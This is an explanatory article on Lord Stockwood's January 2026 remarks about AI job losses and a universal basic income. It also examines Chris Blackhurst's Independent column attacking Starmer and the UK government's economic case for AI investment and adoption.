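# Lord Stockwood's warning on AI job losses and the Starmer government's pursuit of AI investment

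## The interview and the column of January 2026

Jason Stockwood, a British technology executive who sits in the House of Lords as Lord Stockwood, was the United Kingdom's investment minister from September 2025 to July 2026. In late January 2026 he told the Financial Times, in *Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses*, that artificial intelligence (AI) would eliminate some jobs immediately, that the country would have to soften the impact, and that people in government were talking about a universal basic income. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, was then in China with a large business delegation. Within days, Chris Blackhurst's column in The Independent, *Musk and Bezos have given Starmer a worrying glimpse*, accused Starmer of welcoming AI investment while ignoring the job losses that would follow.

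Newspapers used the terms in this argument loosely. Here, a universal basic income (UBI) means a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, with no means test and no requirement to work. Displacement means the loss of a job because AI now does the work. It also includes vacancies that employers leave unfilled for the same reason, so it can affect graduates who have never had a job.

AI investment is money spent on building AI capacity in Britain, including data centres, offices, research and start-ups. AI adoption is employers' use of AI in their own work, wherever the system comes from. Either can easily happen without the other. A law firm in Leeds can adopt an American system without bringing any AI investment to Britain, and a data centre in Wales can serve customers abroad without changing how anyone in Wales works.

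### The minister and his office

Stockwood grew up on a council estate in Grimsby, a port on England's east coast. In City AM's *Investment minister Jason Stockwood*, an October 2025 interview, he credited his start to the "welfare state, free school meals, free university". His official biography, *Lord Stockwood*, lists leadership and board roles at the travel companies lastminute.com and Skyscanner, the dating site Match.com and the online insurance broker Simply Business. As chief executive of Simply Business, he oversaw its sale to the American insurer Travelers in 2017, for about £400m according to Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs* (2026). He also invested in more than a hundred start-ups and bought a stake in Grimsby Town, his hometown football club. In May 2025 he stood as Labour's candidate for mayor of Greater Lincolnshire and lost to Reform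 UK.

Four months later Starmer made him a minister. He replaced Poppy Gustafsson, a former chief executive of the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, who had resigned after less than a year. By convention British ministers sit in Parliament, and Stockwood had no seat, so he received a life peerage, which gave him a non-hereditary place in the House of Lords. He told City AM that he had been "moaning" about how few politicians had real business experience until the prime minister and his officials "called my bluff". He told the Financial Times that he also wanted to be sure the government was preparing the workforce for rapid change. He had therefore already thought about the subject when he made his remarks about AI and jobs in January.

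The investment minister's job is to persuade companies and funds to invest in Britain. Starmer (2024) made it a joint post between the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, and the Department for Business and Trade in a written statement to Parliament that October. The minister oversees the Office for Investment, which answers to both departments and to 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office. The government lists the minister's other responsibilities in *Minister of State (Minister for Investment)* as investor relations, investment events, investment delivery and the board of GREAT, the campaign that promotes Britain abroad.

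In practice, much of this involves solving problems for large investors. The Office for Investment offers them personal help with planning permission, grid connections, skills and visas, and introduces them to regulators and to local and central government, according to its *About us* page. This help would suit a company that wanted to build a data centre but could not get power to the site.

Stockwood's brief did not cover benefits or employment support. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs benefits and job centres, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI at the time. He could not have introduced a basic income, or even commissioned a study of one for the department that would administer it. His view still matters because half of his post was in the Treasury, which would have to fund any basic income. He was well placed to know what colleagues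 were discussing but had no authority to announce it.

### What Stockwood said

Stockwood expected AI to bring "bumpy" changes to society. He said Britain would need "some sort of concessionary arrangement with jobs that go immediately" and would "undoubtedly" have to think carefully about "how we soft-land those industries that go away". To do this, he suggested "some sort of" UBI and "some sort of life-long mechanism as well so people can retrain". When the interviewer asked whether colleagues in government were considering the need for a UBI, he replied that "people are definitely talking about it".

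The wording of the quotation changed slightly as other outlets repeated it. The Financial Times put "universal basic income" in square brackets, which usually means an editor has spelled out or replaced the speaker's words. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, an article for the American magazine Fortune, keeps the same meaning but quotes him as saying "UBI" and gives the retraining idea as a "lifelong learning mechanism".

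Stockwood said "some sort of" three times, and the widely repeated quotations include no amount, start date, list of industries or rule about who would qualify. It is also unclear from them whether he meant a UBI in the strict sense. He was talking about people whose jobs "go immediately" and about industries that "go away". Payments to those people alone, until they found other work, would be transitional income support. A UBI would go to everybody, including the large majority whose jobs survive. The two policies differ enormously in cost and politics, and Stockwood's words fit either. He had earlier suggested that technology companies might pay for a UBI through a windfall levy, a tax on unusually large profits, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that he meant a UBI in the strict sense.

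His remark about colleagues is just as vague. "People" could be cabinet ministers, junior officials or political advisers, and "talking about it" could mean anything from a Treasury paper to a conversation over lunch. The remark supports only the modest claim that some people inside the government were discussing the idea in January 2026.

The interview also covered party politics. In *Universal basic income backed by Labour minister*, O'Donnell (2026) reported for the broadcaster GB News that Stockwood wanted Starmer to lead Labour into the next election. Stockwood called Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, "brilliant", but added that "what we need now is stability". Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July, and Stockwood left office the next day.

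### What the headlines made of it

The Financial Times was the first to overstate the minister's remarks. Its headline described UBI as "needed", and its opening sentence turned his "talking about it" into "talks within government about introducing" one. "Talks" implies a process with participants and a purpose, which "talking about it" does not necessarily imply. The article also said clearly that UBI was not official policy, and most of the retellings kept that caveat.

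O'Donnell went further, writing in his headline that Stockwood "backed" a UBI, which is a fair if generous reading of "some sort of". He also wrote that Stockwood had "confirmed" that the government was "actively discussing the introduction of the benefit", which Stockwood had not done. *UK minister supports UBI amid rising AI-related job losses* (2026), a summary on the news pages of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, replaced Stockwood's "people" with "senior government figures". By 1 February Rogelberg was writing that the government "is weighing the introduction" of a UBI, under a headline in which the minister "calls for" it.

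The most exaggerated version is IBTimes UK's *Musk Warned About AI Replacing Jobs, Now UK Prepares Universal Basic Income*. It says the government is "reportedly exploring" a UBI pilot, a trial with a limited group of people. It names no official, place, budget or start date, and Stockwood doesn't mention a pilot in his quoted remarks. It also says he confirmed the plans "to Fortune", although Rogelberg had credited his remarks to the Financial Times. The article doesn't give enough evidence to treat the pilot as fact.

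Eastern Eye, a weekly for British Asian readers, came closest to what he had said. It reported that Britain "could one day consider" a UBI and summed up the position as "discussed, not adopted".

### Government policy, and the reply that did not come

By January 2026, the last clear official statement on UBI was seven months old. In June 2025 a member of Parliament had asked DWP whether it would assess what foreign trials of UBI implied for employment and poverty. McGovern (2025), in *Basic Income*, replied in one sentence on 2 July that the department was not considering UBI "as an alternative social security system". That wording rules out replacing the benefits system with a UBI, but leaves some room for other ideas, such as a payment on top of existing benefits. The answer also applies only to DWP. Stockwood's colleagues could therefore have been talking about a UBI without making it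 false, but in January 2026 the government had no policy of introducing one.

Neither Downing Street nor the Treasury appears to have replied publicly to the interview. On 29 January, the day other outlets picked up Stockwood's remarks, Downing Street insisted that it still meant to reform the welfare system, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK Government committed to welfare reforms, No 10 says* (2026). It was responding to a report in The Times that Starmer had blocked a new attempt to cut the benefits bill for fear of his own backbenchers. A rebellion by Labour MPs had already forced the government to retreat on welfare the previous July. Ministers could not agree on how to cut spending on benefits, so they had little reason to invite a debate about universal basic income, which would cost more than any existing benefit.

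The nearest thing to an official response came through the House of Lords. Also on 29 January, DSIT was asked what the government would do for workers affected by technological change. Lloyd replied on 12 February that the scale of change "remains uncertain" and that the government was planning for "a range of plausible outcomes" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A second question, on 3 March, was specifically about transitional income support. Lloyd began her reply of 19 March with the AI and the Future of Work Unit, a new government team that studies AI's effect on jobs (*Employment*, 2026).

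### The week of the column

Warnings about AI and work had been building all month. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had spoken of a possible "new era of mass unemployment". At the World Economic Forum in Davos, which Stockwood attended, Jamie Dimon of the American bank JP Morgan had said that governments and businesses must help displaced workers or risk unrest.

- Wednesday 28 January: Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, gave her first speech on AI in that post, at Bloomberg in London. Amazon confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts. Starmer landed in Beijing in the late afternoon, the first British prime minister to visit China since January 2018, as CBBC (2026), the China-Britain Business Council, recorded.
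- Thursday 29 January: British outlets were repeating Stockwood's interview by mid-morning. In Beijing, Starmer met President Xi Jinping. Nearly 60 British businesses and cultural organisations had come with him, according to the government's announcement, *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026).
- Friday 30 January: Starmer was in Shanghai, where a news agency photographed him at the Yuyuan Gardens. Blackhurst's column appeared that day or very soon after.
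- Saturday 31 January: Starmer's visit to China ended.

The column's exact date is unconfirmed, but the evidence suggests the end of the week. The Independent illustrated it with the Shanghai photograph, which makes 30 January the earliest likely date. Blackhurst also referred to research that the bank Morgan Stanley had released "this week", and wrote as if Starmer had yet to come home and read the newspapers.

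Before Stockwood's warning, a cabinet minister, Liz Kendall, had already conceded in public that some people would lose their jobs to AI. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, told her audience: "Some jobs will go. Others will be created in their place." The Financial Times also quoted her that Wednesday as predicting that AI would create more jobs than it removed, though she was "not complacent about that". The prediction is missing from the official text of the speech, but the government cut two passages from that text as political content, and she may have made it in one of those or elsewhere that day. Stockwood's additions were the speed, "immediately", and the mention of a UBI.

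Blackhurst quoted Stockwood accurately and told his readers that UBI was not part of official policy. He then reasoned that if people in government were discussing a UBI, some of them must believe that AI would not replace the jobs it destroyed. The quotation alone does not support that conclusion. Stockwood may well have believed that AI would not replace those jobs, but in the interview he spoke of cushioning people whose work disappears quickly. A minister could want that while still expecting, as Kendall did, that the country would end up with more jobs than before.

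## Blackhurst's argument against Starmer

Blackhurst, a former editor of The Independent, had made up his mind about AI and jobs well before Stockwood gave his interview. *The era of a universal basic income has just got closer* (Blackhurst, 2025), from July 2025, begins with his struggling twice to find a phone number for customer services and finding a robot waiter at a new Thai restaurant near his home, where the previous place had friendly staff. He concluded that "work is slowly but surely disappearing". Unemployment was rising at the time, and many people blamed an increase in national insurance contributions, a payroll tax, but Blackhurst thought the disappearance of work was a far more pressing problem for the government.

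He also described a business gala at which someone asked a panel of entrepreneurs what AI would do to staffing. "Net positive", said a technology boss. Blackhurst suspected he meant profits, and that some employees would go, others would join, and the company would be better off. Much of the later argument depends on the word "net". A net job loss is the number of jobs that employers cut or leave unfilled because of AI, minus the number that AI creates. A robot waiter may mean one job fewer in one restaurant, but we can't tell from that whether another job has appeared elsewhere.

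By January 2026 Blackhurst could cite research from a bank, public warnings from a mayor and a banker, and a minister's mention of a universal basic income.

### The argument in five steps

The January column is short and angry, and it leaves readers to fill in some of the steps. Put as strongly as the text allows, the argument runs like this:

1. The evidence on AI and jobs "is all pointing one way", towards fewer jobs.
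2. More AI investment will therefore bring more redundancies and less hiring.
3. The technology is American and Chinese, so Britain will keep little of the wealth that might have made up for the losses.
4. Ministers know all this, because they are discussing a UBI, but they do not tell the public.
5. The country therefore needs a policy for the losses, and the government should say what it is.

Blackhurst supported his claims about jobs with stories of people who had lost theirs and of parents who complained that graduate recruitment was drying up. He also cited Morgan Stanley's finding, published that week, that Britain was losing more jobs to AI than it was gaining. His point about foreign technology was a reply to a defence he imagined ministers making, that the companies cutting jobs would at least have "some British connection". He thought they would not. He argued that a few people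 would get richer while many others would depend on a state handout, and that nobody had explained how it would be funded.

His final demand was modest. "We need a policy for the downside, Sir Keir", he wrote. He didn't ask Starmer to turn investors away.

### What Tesla and Amazon had announced

The headline names Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos because Tesla and Amazon made news on 28 January. Musk runs Tesla, the electric car maker. Bezos founded Amazon but had stepped down as chief executive four years earlier. Blackhurst treated the two companies' announcements as a sign of what was coming to Britain. He named no British deal with either man's companies, so the examples have no direct bearing on the investment Starmer was seeking.

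Musk told investors that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X cars in the next quarter and use the space in its Fremont, California, factory to build a humanoid robot called Optimus, with a long-term goal of a million a year. According to the transcript published by VectorShift, he explained that "we're really moving into a future that is based on autonomy". The decision was also easier than it sounds because Tesla already made far fewer of these two cars than of its cheaper models, as the public radio network Michigan Public (2026) pointed out.

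Nobody at Fremont was losing a job to a robot. Musk expected the factory to employ more people over time, according to MarketBeat, a financial news site. He also said that Optimus was still in research and development, was doing no significant work in Tesla's factories, and would probably not enter large-scale production before the end of 2026. Even that date needed some caution, since Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the call that Musk had been making promises about autonomy for over a decade and had fallen far behind on them.

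Blackhurst wrote that Tesla's workers would now build a machine that would put "other workers and perhaps them (who knows?)" out of work. That might happen if the robot works and employers find it cheaper than people, but in January 2026 it was a forecast about a product that Tesla had barely begun to make. Musk told the same investors to expect "universal high income" instead of universal basic income, after "a lot of change along the way". As Rogelberg observed, he has said little about how it would work.

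Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs, on top of 14,000 in October. The company was performing very well at the time, according to ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026), so financial trouble doesn't explain the cuts. In a message published by Amazon (2026), its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told staff that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". She did not mention AI, and said that regular rounds of large cuts were "not our plan", though teams would continue to make adjustments.

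Blackhurst conceded that AI did not explain all of the cuts, "far from it", and listed other causes, including the closure of Amazon's remaining Fresh grocery stores. But he insisted that AI explained some of the cuts. His best evidence was an earlier statement by Jassy that greater use of AI would lead to automation and job losses. He also wrongly told readers that "Project Dawn" was Amazon's internal name for its work on AI. It was the codename for the restructuring, as InvestmentNews' *Amazon's 'Project Dawn' email leak accidentally exposes global redundancies* (2026) explains. Staff had learned the name the evening before the announcement, when an executive's email about the job cuts went out too early. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) reported that the email concerned colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica.

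Without Project Dawn, little in the column ties these cuts to AI. Amazon's own account doesn't settle whether AI caused them, because employers may have reasons to leave AI out of a redundancy notice, or may blame it for cuts they would have made anyway. At most, the case supports the claim that a very profitable company was cutting office staff and that its chief executive expected AI to let it cut more.

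### What Khan, Dimon and Amodei said

Sadiq Khan gave his warning on 15 January in his annual speech at Mansion House, in the City of London. Blackhurst quoted him as saying that AI could "usher in a new era of mass unemployment", but left out the start of the sentence, which reads "But used recklessly" in the extracts that Black Country Radio published. The sentence before it lists what AI could do for public services and productivity if "used responsibly". Blackhurst did quote a later passage in which Khan urged Londoners to seize AI's potential, but he dismissed it as an "all-too familiar trope".

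Khan said that if nobody acted, "old roles will disappear faster than new ones are created", according to AGCC, the Aberdeen and Grampian Chamber of Commerce. Computer Weekly's *Mayor of London Sadiq Khan calls for urgent action* reported that he announced a taskforce and free AI training in the same speech. In *AI will be big in London*, a response to the speech on the website OnLondon, Brown noted that the three sectors most open to AI provide 31% of the capital's jobs, almost twice their share across the country. Brown agreed with Khan about the scale of the change but doubted that anyone could control it.

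The taskforce reported in July 2026, and its findings were less alarming than the speech. A "jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026). The taskforce measured AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not by itself mean that a job will disappear. Just over half of London's jobs were in occupations with fairly high exposure but an above-average capacity to adapt. The greater concern was about 600,000 people, many of them women in clerical and administrative work, whose jobs combined higher exposure with less capacity to adapt. Khan now complained that the debate had become "too polarised" between people who thought AI would solve everything and people who predicted mass unemployment.

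Jamie Dimon also qualified his warning at Davos on 21 January, which *Jamie Dimon tells Davos* (Pringle, 2026) reported the same day. According to the World Economic Forum (2026) transcript, his interviewer asked whether half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years. "I don't know about that", he replied. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs, change others and probably add some, and he guessed that JP Morgan would employ fewer people in five years.

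Dimon's remark about unrest came from a thought experiment in which self-driving technology put two million American truck drivers out of work at once. People earning $150,000 a year might then find their next job paid $25,000. "You'll have civil unrest", he said. "So therefore, phase it in." He wanted retraining, help with relocation and payments to top up incomes, and said the bank would accept limits on mass redundancies if society needed them. Fortune (2026) reported that he made the same argument about truck drivers again in February. He did not suggest using less AI. JP Morgan already had about 500 uses for it, and he told the audience that "we're going to deploy it".

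Blackhurst's column does not mention a forecast published the same week by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. In a long essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicted that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Earlier machines took over a limited range of tasks, and workers moved to the rest. Amodei feared that AI would leave them with far less work to move to, because it was "a general labor substitute for humans", as Rogelberg quoted him. Blackhurst could have used this to support his argument. However, Amodei also agreed in another passage that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, which would have been harder for Blackhurst to accommodate.

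Amodei sounded more hopeful by May, when he shared a stage with Dimon in New York. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei now invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the country needs more lawyers. But Amodei also said that AI was moving faster than any earlier technology and could cause "big disruption" before such effects arrived. Lichtenberg wondered whether Amodei had changed his mind or had found that gloomy forecasts were bad for business.

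Their worries deserve attention, but all three were talking mainly about what could happen, and none offered evidence that AI had already reduced employment in Britain. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, took a different view at Davos. He argued that AI was creating jobs in energy, chipmaking and construction, and that the real threat was a shortage of workers.

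### Courting investment while expecting losses

Blackhurst complained that Starmer "seems intent on one and not the other", meaning the investment and not its consequences. If he was accusing Starmer of inconsistency, the argument fails, because a government can seek investment, expect some people to lose their jobs, and still think the country will be better off. Governments do the same whenever they sign a trade deal that will lower prices for everyone and close a few factories. Dimon similarly supported using AI, expected job losses and wanted to help the people who suffered them.

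Trade also shows how compensating people who lose out can go wrong. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Dimon told the Davos audience that it "did not work", and in May he blamed rules that made the benefits too hard to get. The part of Blackhurst's argument that holds up is that the government's policy was incomplete and its public account was one-sided, because the government dwelt on the investment and said much less about the losses.

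Blackhurst's link between investment and redundancies is weaker. Jobs disappear when employers adopt AI, which they could have done even if Starmer had come home from China without any deals. Investment might speed up adoption by bringing in sales teams and engineers to help local companies use the technology, but Blackhurst gave no evidence that it does. His conclusion that the country needs a policy for job losses doesn't depend on this link, because the country would need one even if the losses came without the investment.

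Blackhurst's accusation of silence was too broad. He did not mention Kendall's speech or the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which the government announced that same month. Governments also plan for things they think unlikely, so the talk of a UBI is weak evidence of what ministers expected.

Four of Blackhurst's claims are factual and need evidence that his column doesn't supply: that AI was causing a net loss of British jobs, that AI investment added to that loss, that most of the gains went abroad, and that ministers had no adequate plan. Whether the state should help people who lose their jobs to AI is a political judgement, on which Blackhurst, Stockwood, Khan, Dimon and Amodei broadly agreed. The claim about job losses matters most, because their size determines whether Britain needs better retraining for a few occupations or a new source of income for millions of people.

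## The Starmer government's case for AI investment

The government set out its reasons for wanting AI investment a year before Blackhurst's column. Within days of taking office in July 2024, Starmer asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs a government research agency, to work out how Britain could benefit from AI. Clifford made 50 recommendations, which the government published on 13 January 2025 as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It committed to all 50 the same day.

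### The Action Plan

Clifford wanted Britain to have the computing power, data, skilled people and workable regulation that AI needs. He wanted public services and private employers to use AI much more. He also wanted leading British AI companies, so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". His recommendations included increasing the computing power that the state provides to researchers twentyfold by 2030, setting up a headhunting team to bring top scientists to Britain, and creating a unit to invest public money in AI companies.

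He called this an "asymmetric bet". He admitted that nobody could say what AI would look like in ten years, but the risks of investing too little seemed to him much greater than those of investing too much. He argued that Britain would still benefit from the AI it already had if progress slowed, but that if progress continued, foreigners would make the important decisions about science and work for a country with no stake in the technology. Even if the investment benefited Britain as a whole, some workers, such as paralegals, could still lose their jobs to AI.

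Clifford addressed that possibility briefly in a recommendation about lifelong skills. He was certain that AI would replace some jobs and "augment" many others, but wrote that "an unknown number will be created". His uncertainty fairly reflected the evidence, though ministers later sounded more confident.

Starmer's speech at the launch was mostly about public services. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) began with Deb Kelly, a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to find a blood clot in her brain after a stroke. He then discussed lesson planning, potholes, missed hospital appointments and social workers' paperwork. He argued that AI would make public services "more human" because staff would have more time for the people they served.

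On growth, he argued that investors and researchers were choosing where to settle, so "a battle for the jobs of tomorrow" had already begun. He criticised the previous government for concentrating on safety and leaving the rest to the market, and announced investments by several companies as evidence that his approach was working. He acknowledged that rapid change "can be worrying", particularly when experts warned about safety, but did not mention job losses.

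### How AI Growth Zones work

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government tries to help data centre developers get land, planning permission and large amounts of electricity quickly. Private companies pay for the buildings and the computers. Clifford suggested looking for places with spare power capacity, such as former industrial towns. He proposed Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a pilot.

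By January 2026 the government had chosen five zones: one each in Oxfordshire, the North East of England and Lanarkshire in Scotland, and two in Wales. It offered cheaper energy in the Scottish and North East zones. A new Delivery Unit would help developers with planning, power and finding customers who agree in advance to use a data centre's capacity (known as "offtake"). Each zone would also receive £5 million to help local businesses adopt AI, far less than the billions the government expected companies to spend on construction.

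The UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), was published on 29 January, while Starmer was in Beijing, and counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as met. The achievements it listed included AI helping to read a third of the chest X-rays taken in the National Health Service and a new supercomputer running in Bristol. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) graded the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

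The government calculated the score of 38 itself, and the score counts promises kept, which are easier to measure than results. For example, the government had chosen the zones, but the report listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

The investment figures are also hard to reconcile. On 28 January Kendall said that four zones would generate £100 billion of investment and more than 10,000 jobs. The next day's report gave £28.2 billion and more than 15,000 jobs for five zones. A UK government infographic published with the report put all the investment pledged since January 2025 at £68 billion. Four zones can't account for more than the total, so the figures must cover different periods or count different things.

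### From productivity to jobs

Ministers rarely set out their whole economic argument in one place, but it starts with productivity, or output per hour worked. British productivity has grown slowly since the financial crisis. Had it kept to its pre-2007 trend, it would now be about 16% higher, "and with it wages and living standards", according to *Agentic AI*, a paper from the technology trade body techUK. Lower wages also bring in less tax, which leaves less for public services.

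This assumes that higher productivity raises people's pay. Over long periods it usually has, but the companies that own AI systems could keep more of the gain than employers did with earlier machines. The Treasury may also find the gain harder to tax if those companies are foreign, so Blackhurst's complaint that Britain owns little of the technology matters even if he was wrong about jobs.

The government also argues that AI could raise productivity. In *Measuring up*, Parker quotes the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, as saying that AI had the potential to "transform productivity across the entire economy". Lloyd told the House of Lords in April 2026 that widespread adoption could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

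That range comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper projects gains over ten years by combining estimates of how much AI improves performance on particular tasks, how much of each industry's work it could affect, and how many firms would adopt it. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose AI saves 30% of the cost of the tasks it can help with, those tasks make up 40% of all work, and half of firms adopt it within ten years. Multiplying the three gives a gain of 6%, or roughly 0.6 percentage points a year.

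The range covers three scenarios for countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries. Lloyd's upper figure is slightly high for Britain alone. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), an evidence review published on the day of Kendall's speech, gives the British range as 0.4 to 1.2.

After ten years, an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would leave productivity about 4% higher than otherwise, and an extra 1.3 points would leave it about 14% higher. The larger gain would make up most of Britain's productivity shortfall since 2007, and the smaller about a quarter of it.

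Other economists expect less. In a policy brief on the OECD paper, SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate of only 0.1 points a year, as well as others of about 1 point. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, suggested up to 0.8 points within ten years but thought the effect highly uncertain, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). It also expected most of the benefit in the second half of the decade, so the growth Starmer's government was promising would probably come after it had left office.

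All the larger estimates depend on employers using AI. In mid-2025 only about one in five British firms used it or planned to, according to the UK government review, and fewer than a third of employees used it at firms that had adopted it. Experiments had found that AI sped up consulting work by 25% and writing by 59%, but real jobs are less controlled than experiments. The review found little robust evidence that firms using more AI were more productive overall. It also noted that most of these experiments used older, weaker AI systems, so they may understate what newer ones can do.

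The government sometimes quoted the gains in pounds, but its figures differed widely. Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, citing *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. In a written answer in April 2026, Lloyd gave a range of £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but Clifford's is nearly three times the top of Lloyd's range.

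A rise in productivity within the OECD's range, even a large one, could come with or without job losses. An accountancy firm could raise its productivity by a quarter by doing the same work with eight people instead of ten, or by keeping all ten and taking on more clients.

The government's argument depends on lower costs creating jobs. Cheaper accountancy may attract more clients, as in the Jevons paradox that Amodei invoked, or existing clients may spend their savings elsewhere and create jobs there. Either way, firms have to cut their prices instead of keeping all the savings as profit, and customers have to buy more as a result. Demand has limits, since people don't need extra tax returns just because they are cheaper. The new work also has to go to people, which was Amodei's concern when he called AI a general substitute for human labour.

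New jobs may also take a long time to appear. The political news site PoliticsHome described one forecast in which they took five years to make up for the losses. In the worst case, they took ten years, AI displaced three million British workers, and redundancies peaked at 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s. PoliticsHome said this case was not "particularly likely", because it assumed that AI would be very good at replacing workers but would lead to no new products or services. Even a five-year recovery may not help someone who loses a job at 55.

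Finally, ministers argued that holding back on AI would not save the jobs. Starmer warned at the launch that some countries would export AI breakthroughs and others would have to buy them. Kendall wanted to keep Britain's "foot firmly on the accelerator" because other countries were doing the same. If a foreign insurer uses AI to handle claims for half the cost, a British insurer that refuses to may lose its customers, and its staff will then lose their jobs anyway.

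This argument is the government's best reply to anyone who would rather slow down, but it applies only where foreign companies can compete for the business. That includes much of the City of London, but the argument hardly applies at all to a school office or a local council. Blackhurst could accept it in full and still ask for a policy on job losses.

### Investment or adoption?

Most of this argument is about AI adoption, and the OECD's estimate measures what happens when employers use AI, wherever the system runs. Lloyd's April written answer gave the estimate for adoption, although the question was about how investment in AI technologies affected productivity.

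Kendall came close to making the same distinction. She said Britain should not try to outdo the United States or China in building "the most or the biggest data centres", but could win the race to put AI to use. She wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies.

The government had other reasons for wanting data centres and AI companies in Britain. Clifford thought that domestic computing power would attract researchers and new businesses, and that the state needed some of its own in case foreign supplies were disrupted. Kendall thought it unwise to depend entirely on other countries in defence, finance and healthcare. These are respectable arguments about security and industrial policy, but they don't show how much richer the average British worker would be. It was a mistake to use the productivity estimate in their place.

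### Kendall's speech of 28 January

Kendall spent most of her speech at Bloomberg on the opportunities of AI. She compared her approach to Britain's Olympic funding, which concentrated money on the most promising sports after the team won only one gold medal in 1996. She said AI policy should likewise back the country's strengths, including life sciences, financial services and defence.

She turned to jobs towards the end. She said people were already worried about entry-level graduate jobs in finance, business and law, and about hospitality and retail. She added that advances in robotics could affect a far wider range of work, including in the public sector. She did not predict losses in any particular industry, but she said she wanted to "level with the public" and conceded that some jobs would go. She promised help for workers, including more training and the AI and the Future of Work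 Unit, and said the government would protect communities from "the mistakes of past industrial change".

Her statement that "We know that AI will create more good jobs" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, or just that it will create some additional good jobs. The Financial Times quoted a clearer prediction, which does not appear in the official text.

One of her two reasons for optimism was that new jobs were already appearing in the AI Growth Zones, in Newcastle, where the software company Sage is based, and in Bristol, where the chip designer Graphcore is based. That shows AI creates some jobs, which hardly anyone disputes. The 15,000 jobs attributed to the zones would be welcome in Lanarkshire, but we can infer very little from them about the country as a whole.

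Kendall's other reason was that new technologies had always destroyed some jobs and created others. That is a reasonable starting point, and anyone who expects AI to be different should explain why. Kendall herself gave one possible reason when she called AI "an Industrial Revolution in a decade". Earlier workers had much longer to retrain, move or retire, and even then some towns took generations to recover. If she is right about the speed, the past is less reassuring than she suggested.

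Kendall may turn out to be right, but "we know" was too strong. She cited no study or model that compared jobs gained with jobs lost, and the government does not seem to have had one. The UK government review published that day listed the rate of new job creation among the "significant evidence gaps". PoliticsHome quoted the employment minister, Diana Johnson, as saying that DWP had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact.

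She repeated the concession in the House of Commons a week later, saying that AI was creating and changing jobs but "will also displace jobs", according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *AI* (2026). In the House of Lords on 25 February, a Labour peer asked whether the government should test its plans against a future in which AI removed jobs much faster than it created them. According to the parliamentary monitoring site Westminster Brief, the minister called the concern "right" but did not agree to the test, and instead talked about training and the unit.

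### What Starmer said about jobs

Kendall's speech is evidence against Blackhurst's claim that nobody had discussed the losses in public until Stockwood "broke cover", and Clifford had written about them in an official document a year earlier. Blackhurst's narrower charge, that Starmer ignored the losses "in public anyway", is much better supported.

Before he became prime minister, Starmer said in an interview reported in Computer Weekly's *London Tech Week* that some jobs people were doing "will almost certainly be done by AI", and he called for a discussion with business about the consequences. He became more guarded in office. In *Prime Minister's remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, Starmer (2025) told an industry audience that some people "worry about AI taking their jobs". He said the debate "has been had many times" and "we need to push past it".

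The Next Web's *Starmer tells UK to 'push past' AI job fears* (2025) reported this alongside warnings from technology executives, including the head of the Swedish payments company Klarna, who said AI had already helped it cut its workforce from 5,500 to 3,000. Starmer announced a large training programme in the same speech. But he also described "social fear" as a far greater obstacle to adoption than regulation, treating the worry mainly as something that might stop people from using AI, and did not discuss whether it was justified.

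His foreword to the January 2026 progress report was no more candid. It promised people the "skills and confidence to thrive" but didn't mention that anyone might lose a job, although Kendall's speech the day before its publication had given him an easy opportunity to say so.

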